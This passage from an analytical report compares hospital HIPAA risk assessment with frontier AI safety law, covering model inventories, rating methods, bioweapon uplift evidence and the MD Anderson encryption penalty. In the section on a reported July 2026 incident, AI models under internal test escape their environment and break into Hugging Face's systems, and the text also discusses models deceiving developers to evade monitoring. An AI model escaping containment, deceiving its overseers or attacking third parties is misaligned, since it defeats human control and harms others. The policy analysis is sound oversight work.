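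But patient records stay where somebody puts them, while a model with access to other software can take actions in that software. A developer therefore has to record what each copy of its model can reach, as well as where the copy is. The table lists what such an inventory would contain and how California's SB 53 treats each item. The right-hand column follows the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

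| Item | What to record | Treatment in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models still in training | Current abilities; who can use them; what the training systems connect to | No model report yet; the framework must cover the security of unreleased weights |
| Models in internal use | Which staff and automated agents use them, and with what permissions | The framework must cover the risk; the state receives summaries of assessments |
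| Test environments | Network connections; passwords and keys within reach; who monitors the test | No specific duty |
| Fine-tuned versions (models given further training) | What the training changed, including any safeguard it removed | New model report if the developer releases a "substantially modified" version |
| Released weights | What others could do by modifying them | Model report at release |
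| Outside hosts and testers | Where copies run and who can get at them | Access mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment |
| Tools given to agents | Accounts, internet access, ability to run code or spend money | No specific duty |

Fine-tuned versions are easy to overlook. A developer may train a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, to find out what the model is capable of. That version can be the most hazardous in the company, but a process that starts from product launches will miss it because it will never be launched.

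Released weights are a different problem because the developer cannot get them back. Other people can remove the safeguards or add new abilities, so the assessment at release has to cover those modified versions too. Hospitals have no real counterpart to this, since they never deliberately release their records to the public.

A large developer may save thousands of intermediate versions of a model during training, and assessing each one would be impractical. It can group versions that have similar abilities, safeguards and access, then assess the most dangerous member of each group. If it excludes a group, it should give a reason that others can check, such as "We excluded models below this size because they failed these tests."

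### What the AI laws cover

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risk from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, but it requires a model report only when a developer deploys the model. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, and access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. A developer could therefore use a model internally and share it with outside testers for months before publishing any report on it.

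The act partly fills this gap through the safety framework. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that before a company uses a model extensively in-house, it must set out its risk assessments and safeguards and say why it thinks they are adequate. The framework must also address the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. But the act defines neither "internal use" nor "extensively". A developer could decide that a model under test is not yet in use, or that use by a team of fifty people is not extensive.

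The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk are confidential. California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to people who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. According to the California Assembly analysis, late amendments to the bill removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements.

There is good reason to keep the assessment confidential, because a candid account of how a model evaded monitoring could help others repeat it. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking the assessment's scope. If a developer's summary leaves out its test environments, only the developer and a few state officials can notice.

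The wording may also leave a loophole, because requiring a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk does not clearly require a new assessment every three months. A developer that assessed nothing for three months might argue that it had nothing to summarise. Skipping the assessment would be hard to reconcile with its duty to follow its own framework, but only if the framework said how often to assess internal use.

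New York's RAISE Act also covers internal use, and it requires a detailed description of how the company handles the risks from it. A framework that says only that the company "considers risks from internal use" would be hard to defend as detailed.

The EU's code of practice covers more of a model's life. Companies that sign it agree to assess systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle, including during development, and to run lighter evaluations at trigger points set in advance. A company might test a model each time the computing power used in training doubles. But the full model report is due only when the model reaches the market, and the code applies to models that a company sells or plans to sell in the EU. It might not apply to a model that a company kept indefinitely for its own use.

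### The OpenAI testing incident of July 2026

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. OpenAI made its own incident public itself, although no California rule required it to.

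The state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The act's definition of a critical safety incident makes that unsurprising. The definition has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
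- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A break-in that injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage falls outside the first three. The fourth requires deception but no injury, and it excludes behaviour during a test designed to elicit it. Whether the fourth applies would depend largely on whether the OpenAI models deceived anyone or simply found a way out.

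Legislators narrowed this definition through late amendments, which the Assembly analysis says limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The act's separate chapter on whistleblowers keeps a slightly wider version, in which unauthorised access to weights also counts if it damages property.

The incident exposed two gaps in the law, because the models were being tested rather than deployed and the harm was well short of a catastrophe. Extending the law to test environments would not by itself have made the incident reportable, because the definition of an incident would still have required much worse harm.

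OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. According to Constantin, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It proposed defining such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

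This would close much of both gaps, because it covers models under test and applies even if no one has been hurt. It is still narrow, since a model that escaped its test environment but stayed within the developer's own systems would not meet the definition, which requires a third party to be involved. Monitoring also differs from assessment. A developer could monitor a test perfectly and report the break-in on time without having assessed, before the test began, what the model could reach.

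Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had a broader complaint. Pho reports that Wiener thought Governor Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047, the stricter 2024 bill, and should have gone with that original draft. SB 1047 would have put duties on developers before they began training a covered model. Both SB 1047 and OpenAI's proposal would thus apply earlier in a model's life, but SB 1047 would have required far more at that stage. In *Trust but Verify*, which came out after the incident, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also treat SB 53 as unfinished, and say California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

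The incident is good evidence of a gap in the law but weaker evidence about OpenAI's risk assessment. OpenAI may have listed the test environment and misjudged how secure it was, or it may never have considered it. State officials could learn which from the confidential summaries, but the public can't read them. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules because of the breakout, which suggests that the company found the old ones inadequate.

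### When to redo the assessment

HHS sets no fixed interval for a risk analysis. According to its guidance, some covered entities repeat the analysis every year and others as needed, for example every three years. HHS also calls for another look after a security incident, a change of ownership, or turnover among key staff or managers, and when an organisation plans to adopt new technology. It prefers organisations to do the analysis while planning a change, because fixing problems afterwards takes more work.

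Scheduled reviews and event-triggered reviews fail in different ways. A yearly review describes the organisation on one day of the year, so a server reconfiguration like the one at NewYork-Presbyterian, if made a month later, may go unreviewed for eleven months. An event trigger avoids that wait, but only if somebody notices the event and admits that it matters. Health Fitness Corporation, a business associate, paid $227,816 after its misconfigured software exposed ePHI on the web for several years. According to Foley & Lardner, the company did not do a thorough risk analysis until years after the problem came to light.

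A fixed schedule is also easier to enforce, since an auditor can quickly check a date. It also catches gradual changes, such as when a hospital adds small systems one at a time and no single addition seems worth a review. But OHSU's six analyses show that an organisation can repeat its analysis every two years or so and keep missing the same data if it starts from the same incomplete list each time.

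A sensible organisation therefore uses both, and must decide which events count. A change is significant if it could alter a conclusion in the existing assessment. To apply that rule, the assessors have to write down what each conclusion depends on. Suppose a developer rates the risk of a cyberattack by its model as low, partly because the model has no internet access. If an engineer later gives the model a web browser, that rating loses part of its basis, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

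SB 53 handles this case poorly. A developer must produce a new model report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, and the developer explains in its own framework what counts as substantial. A new tool may not count as a modification of the model at all. The EU code is better because it requires an updated model report when there is good reason to think the old justification no longer holds, and its examples include new tools and more computing power at the time of use.

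For a frontier developer, a useful list of triggers would include at least these:

- a test result close to a capability threshold
- new tools, permissions or network access
- further training, or the removal of a safeguard
- a new group of users, inside or outside the company
- a serious incident or near miss, including one at a competitor
- a better testing method that reveals abilities the old tests missed

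Competitors belong on the list because developers train and test their models in similar ways. After OpenAI disclosed the July breakout, any other company testing agents in a closed environment had a reason to check that environment, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days.

The yearly cycle suits frontier AI poorly because the models change so fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At the reported rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year and by nearly 80% in the three months between summaries to the Office of Emergency Services.

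METR's tasks are mostly about software, so this figure is weak evidence about biological weapons, and a model that can work ten times as long isn't ten times as dangerous. The figure matters most when an assessment finds a model safe because it isn't capable enough to do the harm. The faster models improve, the sooner that finding stops being true of the company's newest model. A finding that rests on safeguards may last longer, but it can suddenly stop being true if somebody finds a way around them.

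| Rule | Calendar | Events |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | None fixed | Incidents, new owners, staff turnover, new technology (examples in HHS guidance) |
| SB 53 | Framework review at least yearly; internal-use summaries every three months by default | Release of a new or substantially modified model; other triggers that the developer sets |
| EU code of practice | Framework review at least yearly; model reports on the most capable models every six months, with exceptions | Material changes in abilities, tools or use; serious incidents; trigger points that the company sets |

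SB 53 requires a yearly review of the framework, which describes the company's method and can reasonably last longer than a test result. But a yearly review becomes a problem if the company waits for it to think about risk. The act allows the company to revise its framework more often, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

A team that must write a full report every week will soon start copying last week's. It is better for the team to check briefly, after every listed change, whether any assumption in the last assessment has failed, and to redo the full assessment only if one has. The lighter evaluations in the EU code work roughly this way.

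### A test for scope and timing

A reader with an assessment in hand, whether from a hospital or an AI developer, can put these questions to it:

1. Does it list what it covers, and give a reason for each thing it leaves out?
2. Choose a few systems from some other source. Does each one appear in the assessment?
3. For each system or model, does it record what that system can reach, as well as where it is?
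4. On what date, and on which version, did the assessors do the work? What has changed since?
5. Does it name the changes that would make its conclusions invalid, and the person who must then reopen it?

The second question is the most powerful because the organisation did not choose the sample. At Affinity, a reader could have started from the photocopier lease. At OHSU, asking a few staff where they stored their files might have been enough. An auditor inside an AI company could take its cloud computing bills and look for each running model in the assessment. An outsider could use product announcements, the list of models on sale and news of partnerships with testers.

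An outsider applying this to an AI developer often won't be able to tell whether the assessment covers internal systems, because the relevant summaries are confidential. That is a reason to ask the company or the regulator, but it doesn't prove an omission. If the assessment leaves out a system the company has publicly described, that is much stronger evidence, because the company knew about the system. An old date is weaker evidence than either. An assessment from eighteen months ago may still be sound for a dental practice where nothing has changed, but a frontier developer will almost certainly have replaced the model it assessed then.

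## Rating the risks so that the rating can be wrong

After a hospital lists its laptops, or a developer lists its models, it has to decide which to worry about first. Most organisations express that decision as a rating, such as "low" or "high". Whether the rating is specific enough to be wrong depends on what the assessors estimated and how much of their reasoning they wrote down.

### The method step by step

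The HHS Office for Civil Rights (2010) took the main definitions in its risk analysis guidance from NIST's *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US agency that writes security guidelines for the federal government. It replaced that edition ten years later, and NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) explains in more detail how to estimate likelihood. Combining the two agencies' advice fills out the method that the hospital used for its laptops, in seven steps:

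1. Name the threat. OCR's examples include floods, power failures, malicious software and careless data entry. "Crime" is too broad to estimate, but "a thief takes a nurse's laptop from a parked car" is not.
2. Find the vulnerability. It need not be technical, since a missing policy also counts.
3. Examine the existing safeguards.
4. Estimate the likelihood. NIST splits this into the chance that the event happens within a stated period and the chance that it then does harm. For a human attacker, the first estimate depends on what the attacker wants, can do and is likely to target.
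5. Estimate the impact, in words or numbers.
6. Combine likelihood and impact into a level of risk.
7. Record the reason for every value. Other experts can then check whether they get the same result from the same data, and the organisation can repeat the exercise later and compare.

Many attacks exploit several weaknesses in turn, so NIST suggests describing a whole scenario instead of pairing each threat with one weakness. It also warns that the starting point can bias the result. Starting once from attackers and once from the most valuable data catches more risks, because a team that thinks only of burglars and ransomware gangs may overlook a backup that any contractor can open.

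For the sixth step, OCR mentions averaging the likelihood and impact scores, but this can give very different risks the same rating. On a scale of 1 to 5, a very unlikely event (1) that would be ruinous (5) averages 3, and so does a near-certain event (5) that would be trivial (1). A developer that averaged its scores would rate almost every catastrophe as medium. Multiplying the scores has the same problem, because both events come out at 5. Multiplying real quantities, such as a yearly probability and a monetary loss, avoids it.

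### A stolen laptop

In this example with invented figures, a nurse's unencrypted laptop has a 2% chance of being stolen each year. It holds 1,500 patient records, and losing them would cost the hospital $100 per record in letters, lawyers and staff time. Encrypting the laptop would cost $60 a year.

Anyone can read the disk, so a theft exposes everything on it. The loss would be 1,500 × $100 = $150,000, and the expected loss per year is 2% of that, or $3,000.

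Encryption makes a theft less likely to cause harm, though no less likely to happen. Suppose it fails in one theft out of twenty, because the nurse left the laptop unlocked or taped the password to the lid. Encryption then costs the hospital $60 and cuts the expected loss by $2,850, to 2% × 5% × $150,000 = $150.

These figures don't need to be accurate. Encryption would still pay for itself if thefts were forty times rarer than the hospital assumed, so an assessor who has done this calculation can stop researching theft rates and order the software.

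The hospital can also find out that its estimate was wrong. If it has 200 such laptops, a 2% rate predicts about four thefts a year. If thieves take twelve, the rate was almost certainly too low. If the assessors had written only "theft: low", twelve thefts would not have contradicted them. The expected loss across all 200 laptops is $600,000 a year, even though a 2% risk may look tolerable for one laptop. NIST warns that a risk that materialises repeatedly can add up to more than an organisation can bear.

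The answer changes for a laptop that holds only 20 records. A theft would then cost $2,000, and encryption would save $38 a year, less than its $60 cost. On these figures, the hospital should not encrypt the laptop. But the $100 per record covers only the hospital's own costs. If each exposed record also costs the patient $100 on average, encryption saves $76 a year and is worth buying.

Assessors have to say whose losses they are counting. OCR's guidance defines impact as the effect on the organisation, whereas NIST also counts harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation. For a laptop, the choice matters only in marginal cases. But nearly all the harm from a catastrophe caused by an AI model would fall on people outside the company, so a developer that counted only its own losses would badly underestimate the impact.

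### A chain of probabilities for AI misuse

A developer can describe misuse of its model in the same way, with more links in the chain. The table gives a hypothetical example in which groups try to cause mass deaths with a pathogen.

| Link | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Groups that try in a given year and turn to the model for help | 20 |
| Chance that a group gets past the model's safeguards | 1 in 10 |
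| Chance that such a group would succeed without the model | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 |
| Effect of the model's help on that chance | Doubles it |
| Deaths if a group succeeds | 10,000 |

Two groups a year get the model's help, which doubles each group's chance of success. At the bottom of the range in the third row, the model therefore adds 2 × 1/10,000, or a 1 in 5,000 chance of a catastrophe each year. At the top, it adds a 1 in 50 chance. The expected number of extra deaths ranges from 2 to 200 a year because of one link that nobody can measure directly.

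A forty-fold error didn't change the decision about the laptop, but a hundred-fold error could change this one. A developer willing to accept a risk of one in 1,000 per year could release the model if the low figure is right, but not if the high one is. Choosing a figure in the middle, such as one in 500, isn't safe either. If the low and high figures are equally likely, their average is about one in 100, because the high figure contributes nearly all of it.

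Multiplying the links also assumes they are independent, which they probably aren't. The groups that get past the safeguards are likely to be more skilled, and so more likely to succeed. If the third row describes an average group, the result understates the risk.

Even a range this wide is useful because it shows where people disagree, although it doesn't settle whether the developer should release the model. Two experts who argue about whether the model is "safe" may find that they agree on four of the five links and should focus on the fifth.

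### Evidence about events that have never happened

The hospital could replace its invented theft rate with police figures or its own records. There are no such statistics for mass-casualty attacks aided by an AI model, so a developer has to find indirect evidence about each link.

Capability tests give the model questions or tasks and score its answers. They are easy to repeat, but they measure the model alone, not a person using it. A low score may also mean that the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis of one of Anthropic's models, raises this problem about a test of designing RNA sequences. People had two to three hours, while the model had a budget of one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had between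 two and ten times the model's resources. Passing such a test shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might still pass under other conditions.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations have saturated and no longer measure gains in ability.

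In red-teaming, a developer asks people to attack its safeguards or try to get dangerous help from its model. Even if every attempt fails, the result is limited evidence of safety. After 300 independent failed attempts, the upper limit on the true success rate, at 95% confidence, is still about 1% (roughly three divided by the number of attempts). This estimate assumes that the test attempts resemble real ones, and a determined attacker may have months to look for a trick the testers missed.

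Expert elicitation means asking specialists for estimates, preferably as ranges with reasons. For some links, such as the number of groups that would try, there may be little other evidence. Experts can be badly wrong, so it helps to also ask them about something that a test will soon settle and compare their estimates with the result.

The developer can allow for missing evidence with a safety margin. It can treat a model as dangerous at a score well below the one that worries it, or it can strengthen a link that it controls. If it cuts the chance of getting past the safeguards from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the risk in the table falls a hundredfold, wherever the third link lies in its range. By the rule above, demonstrating this reduction would take about 3,000 attacks, all of them unsuccessful.

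A wider safety margin can block more legitimate requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company chose a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" in its cybersecurity safeguards while it worked on blocking fewer legitimate requests. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past its safeguards.

### The trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence about the fourth link, how much a model helps, comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus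 that laboratories use to carry genes.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received no protocol and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance.

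That measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed them, a difference well within what chance would produce.

The other results were more favourable to the models. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

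A developer that cited this trial as proof of "no uplift" would be claiming too much. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

In a survey accompanying the trial, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were far too high, and the main measure did not show the expected benefit from AI. Because the forecasters had given numbers, everyone could see how far off they were, which would have been harder if they had only predicted "meaningful uplift".

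If the invented chain used the trial's estimate of 1.4 instead of 2 for how much the model multiplies the chance of success, the added risk would be less than half the earlier figure. With the trial's estimate of 2.62, it would be about 60% higher. The two results differ by a factor of about four, far less than the hundred-fold range in the third link. But the trial provides almost no evidence about that link, because the 6.6% who finished without AI had a fully equipped laboratory and separate, simplified tasks, and they didn't have to acquire any materials.

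Small gains might also compound. If each of five consecutive tasks became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all five would be more than five times as likely. There was no sign of this in the trial, where the pooled estimate for finishing all three core tasks was only 1.3, but that estimate is also uncertain.

The trial's biggest limit is its age. It used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times. Its participants were novices with four hours of training in how to use the models. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is a good measure of what those novices could do with those models, but a developer assessing a new model would need to repeat it.

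### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Developers often can't wait for a trial that takes a summer, so they use a mixture of tests to decide whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, concerns known weapons, and the higher, CB-2, concerns novel ones.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one model on 9 November. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do beneficial research. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2.

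The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the evidence. In one exercise, teams used the model to write reports on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work.

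Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold, which seems the right question. If Anthropic had announced beforehand that a feasibility score of 6 or higher would count as crossing CB-2, a score of 3 would clearly have been a pass, and a later score of 7 would have been hard to dismiss.

Anthropic's approach has some merit, because one score from a few graders is a crude measure of whether a model can replace a rare expert, and a fixed cut-off could be too high or too low. Anthropic also named specific weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it considered disqualifying for CB-2, and reported that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them. This judgment is falsifiable to a degree, because a later model might overcome those weaknesses, but a small group still decides whether it has. The outside review of Mythos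 5.1 agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but estimated that some of the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three commenting on chemical weapons.

Mowshowitz also argues that each model does modestly better than the last, and that one day a model, or somebody using it, will overcome the remaining weaknesses. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

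Some arithmetic shows why a jump is plausible. Suppose a project has five steps, and a person using a model has a 90% chance of success at each of the first four but only a 1% chance at the fifth. The whole project then succeeds about 0.7% of the time. Perfecting the first four steps would raise that only to 1%, so several new models might seem to change little. If the next model raises the fifth step to 50% while the others are still at 90%, overall success rises to about 33%, a fifty-fold increase.

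A developer can partly guard against this by scoring each step separately, as Hong and colleagues did. It would then know that its low rating depends on one weak step and could watch that step. It could also predict the next model's score on each step before testing. If the predictions are often too low, the developer needs a wider safety margin. Neither measure helps if the jump comes from a step that nobody thought to test.

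### How to recognise an empty rating

A familiar way to rate risks is a coloured grid of likelihood against impact, with cells in green, amber and red. NIST recommends tables for combining ratings consistently, but the ratings are empty if nobody has defined "likely" or recorded why a risk belongs in its row.

A percentage can be equally uninformative about risk. HHS's *Cybersecurity Newsletter April 2018* (2018) reproduces a sample checklist that scores an organisation against clauses of the Security Rule, giving it 100% for its policy on disciplining staff and 50% for its review of system activity. HHS points out that such a table measures compliance with particular regulations and does not identify or assess any risk. A hospital could score 100% on every line without knowing that its nurses use laptops.

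A capability threshold can be worded so that no result could cross it. For example, a threshold might apply only if a model enables an untrained person to build a weapon "with no other assistance". Everyone has some other assistance, even if only a search engine, so no experiment could meet that condition. A reader can check for this problem by asking the developer to describe, before it runs its evaluations, a result that would cross the threshold.

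A company can also change the threshold. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the same risk report, from August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give such actors significant uplift, but judged them to be below the new threshold. On a plain reading, such a model might well have crossed the old one.

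The new wording is arguably better because it describes a specific way a catastrophe could happen. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls that a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He also expects developers to change their thresholds whenever a model technically crosses one in a way that seems harmless. If he is right, crossing a threshold doesn't by itself determine what a developer does next. A developer could limit the damage by announcing any change before it tests the next model, and by publishing the result under both the old and new wording.

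The last sign is text that would fit any company, like the template manuals that HIPAA auditors received. Another company couldn't copy a finding like "No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility" into its own assessment, because it describes what happened when particular people used a particular model.

### Words or numbers

OCR accepts ratings in either numbers or words, and there are good reasons to use words. A dental practice with two laptops has no theft statistics, so if its consultant enters a 2.3% chance of theft, the figure will look measured when it is a guess. "High, because the laptop leaves the building every day, anyone can read the disk, and it holds every patient's file" is a better rating because a colleague could check and dispute each reason. NIST similarly says that numerical assessments lose much of their rigour when assessors hide subjective judgements in them.

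Verbal ratings can also work in a long argument. The section on misaligned AI in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of numbered claims with verbal likelihoods, for example that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A critic can dispute one claim without disputing the rest, which would be harder if Anthropic had published a single probability of disaster.

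But verbal ratings are hard to compare or combine. A hospital that has rated thirty risks as "high" doesn't know which to fix first, and a developer can't multiply "unlikely" by "somewhat likely". Two people can agree on "unlikely" when one means 30% and the other means one in a million. In the chain of probabilities above, that difference would affect the result more than any of the evidence.

NIST describes a compromise in which assessors use clearly defined scales or bands. "Unlikely" might mean less than once in ten years for a stolen laptop, or less than one chance in 10,000 a year for a catastrophe. A band that covers a factor of ten reflects how little the assessors know, but is still narrow enough that a rating can turn out to be wrong.

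Numerical estimates are most worth the effort when a decision depends on the size of the risk, such as whether to pay for encryption or how strong a safeguard has to be. Assessors should give each estimate as a range, with the time period it covers and the reason for it. If they can't defend even a range, they can still write down what they would expect to see if their rating were too low. For the laptops, that might be a second theft within a year. For a developer that considers its model too weak to help an expert, it might be a report that scores 6 for feasibility.

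## Turning findings into safeguards

Estimating the cost of laptop theft helps a hospital's patients only once the hospital encrypts its laptops. Acting on a finding is also the strongest sign that an assessment was substantive, because acting is expensive. A consultant can write a convincing page about laptop theft in an afternoon, but encrypting 200 laptops takes money and staff time, and postponing the release of an AI model can cost far more.

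An outsider also needs dated records that connect the finding to the action to judge whether the analysis led to the safeguard. For example, if a hospital encrypts its laptops because of a discount and analyses the risk afterwards, the invoice will predate the analysis.

### The records that prove it

The table shows five such records for the 200 laptops in the earlier example. Encrypting each laptop costs $60 a year. The last row uses the earlier assumption that encryption fails in one theft out of twenty, which leaves an expected loss of $150 a year per laptop.

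| Record | Example | What tends to happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The head of IT security, by name | Each department assumes that another is doing the work |
| Deadline | All 200 laptops by 30 June | The project stays "in progress" for years |
| Budget | $12,000 a year, with the finance director's approval | The owner has a task and no money |
| Evidence of completion | A software report listing 200 encrypted serial numbers, plus a spot check of ten laptops | Staff report the job as done once they have written a policy |
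| Signed acceptance of the remaining risk | The chief executive accepts an expected loss of $30,000 a year, for one year | Nobody ever decided to live with the risk |

The Security Rule's risk management clause does not mention owners, deadlines or budgets, but the evidence OCR described in its 2026 video covers much of this.

The signed acceptance matters most when an organisation decides not to act. That can be reasonable, since no hospital can remove every risk. The person who signs should have the authority to pay for the fix, and should give a reason and a review date. If a junior engineer signs, the risk may have been accepted only because the engineer had no budget to fix it. AI developers can keep the same kind of record. METR (2025) published an example safety framework, based mainly on the EU code of practice, that includes a section on deciding whether to accept a risk.

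### MD Anderson's laptops

The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center, in Houston, identified its risk correctly but took years to act. Two decisions titled *The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center*, one by an administrative law judge (HHS Departmental Appeals Board, 2018) and one on appeal (HHS Departmental Appeals Board, 2019), reconstruct the events from the hospital's own files.

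| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | A thief steals a laptop with data on about 4,000 patients |
| 2006 | The security manual requires staff to encrypt confidential data on portable media |
| 2007 | The hospital rates the security of mobile media as a high risk |
| 2008 | It plans to start encrypting laptops and desktops the following year |
| 2009 | It puts the project on hold for lack of money, with none of its several thousand laptops encrypted |
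| February 2011 | An internal ranking lists unencrypted portable devices as "high probability, high impact" |
| August 2011 | A new timetable schedules mass encryption for May to August 2012 |
| 30 April 2012 | A thief steals an unencrypted laptop from a doctor's home, with data on 29,021 people |
| May 2012 | Mass encryption begins |
| July 2012 | A trainee loses an unencrypted thumb drive with data on 2,264 people |
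| September 2012 | The hospital starts handing out encrypted thumb drives |
| January 2013 | It reports that it has encrypted 98% of its managed computers |
| Late November 2013 | A visiting researcher loses an unencrypted thumb drive with data on 3,598 people; more than 4,400 computers remain unencrypted |

The hospital's findings would meet most of the criteria for a good risk rating because they named a specific weakness, ranked it high and pointed to a fix. The University of Texas also had evidence that the fix worked. A June 2012 memo noted that encryption had prevented several serious exposures when laptops were lost or stolen.

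For years, the hospital did not fully follow through on its risk findings. Its encryption project had no budget in 2009. The judge found no sign that the hospital had protected the laptops in another way while it waited, and the appeals board found that it had never written the justification that the Security Rule requires from anyone who chooses not to encrypt.

The hospital's 2011 timetable had already set May 2012 as the start of encryption, but the theft seems to have sped up the work. According to an internal email from June 2012, the president's office had ordered that every laptop be encrypted within 72 to 90 hours. If the hospital had not paused in 2009, it might have encrypted the stolen laptop in time. But a central project could have missed that laptop, because the doctor had bought it with hospital funds and used it at home.

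The 98% figure shows how a completion rate can mislead when the inventory behind it is incomplete. It covered only "managed" computers, those that reported to one of the hospital's central management systems. Ten months later, more than a tenth of the hospital's computers were unencrypted, probably because the second count included machines that the first had left out.

### The $4.3 million penalty

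In March 2017 OCR proposed a penalty of $4,348,000 for two violations. For failing to encrypt, it charged $2,000 a day for the 674 days from 24 March 2011 to 25 January 2013, or $1,348,000. For disclosing patient data in 2012 and 2013, it charged $1,000 per person, up to $1.5 million a year, which it took to be the legal maximum.

MD Anderson argued that the rule required only "a mechanism" for encryption, and that its passwords, training and written policies provided one. The judge disagreed. The rule let the hospital choose its own method, but the judge held that once it had chosen encryption, it was "obligated to make it work". The appeals board upheld the whole penalty in February 2019.

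MD Anderson also complained that the judge had relied on self-critical risk assessments the hospital had given OCR voluntarily. This is the problem of candour again, since a hospital with vaguer files would have been harder to penalise. Even so, OCR classed the violations as "reasonable cause", the second-lowest of four levels of blame, and did not allege wilful neglect, although the hospital had known about the risk for years.

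### Why the Fifth Circuit threw it out

The hospital then took the case to the federal appeals court that covers Texas. According to JD Supra, it was the first covered entity to challenge a HIPAA fine at that level. On 14 January 2021 the court vacated the penalty and sent the case back to HHS. In *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS*, Oldham (2021), writing for the three judges, called the penalty "arbitrary, capricious, and otherwise unlawful" for four reasons.

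The regulation requires an organisation to "implement a mechanism to encrypt" patient data. MD Anderson had a policy requiring encryption, encrypted thumb drives for staff, training in how to use them, and tools for encrypting emails and some files. The regulation does not specify how effective a mechanism must be or how strictly an organisation must enforce it. Oldham imagined an organisation that encrypts a million thumb drives but accidentally misses three. On HHS's reading, it would be in violation.

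The regulation defines disclosure as releasing, transferring, providing access to or divulging information outside the organisation. The court read each of these as an act by the organisation, and held that someone outside must receive the information. HHS conceded that it could not prove anyone had. HHS had warned that this reading would make the rule hard to enforce, and Judge Oldham replied that the department could propose a different rule.

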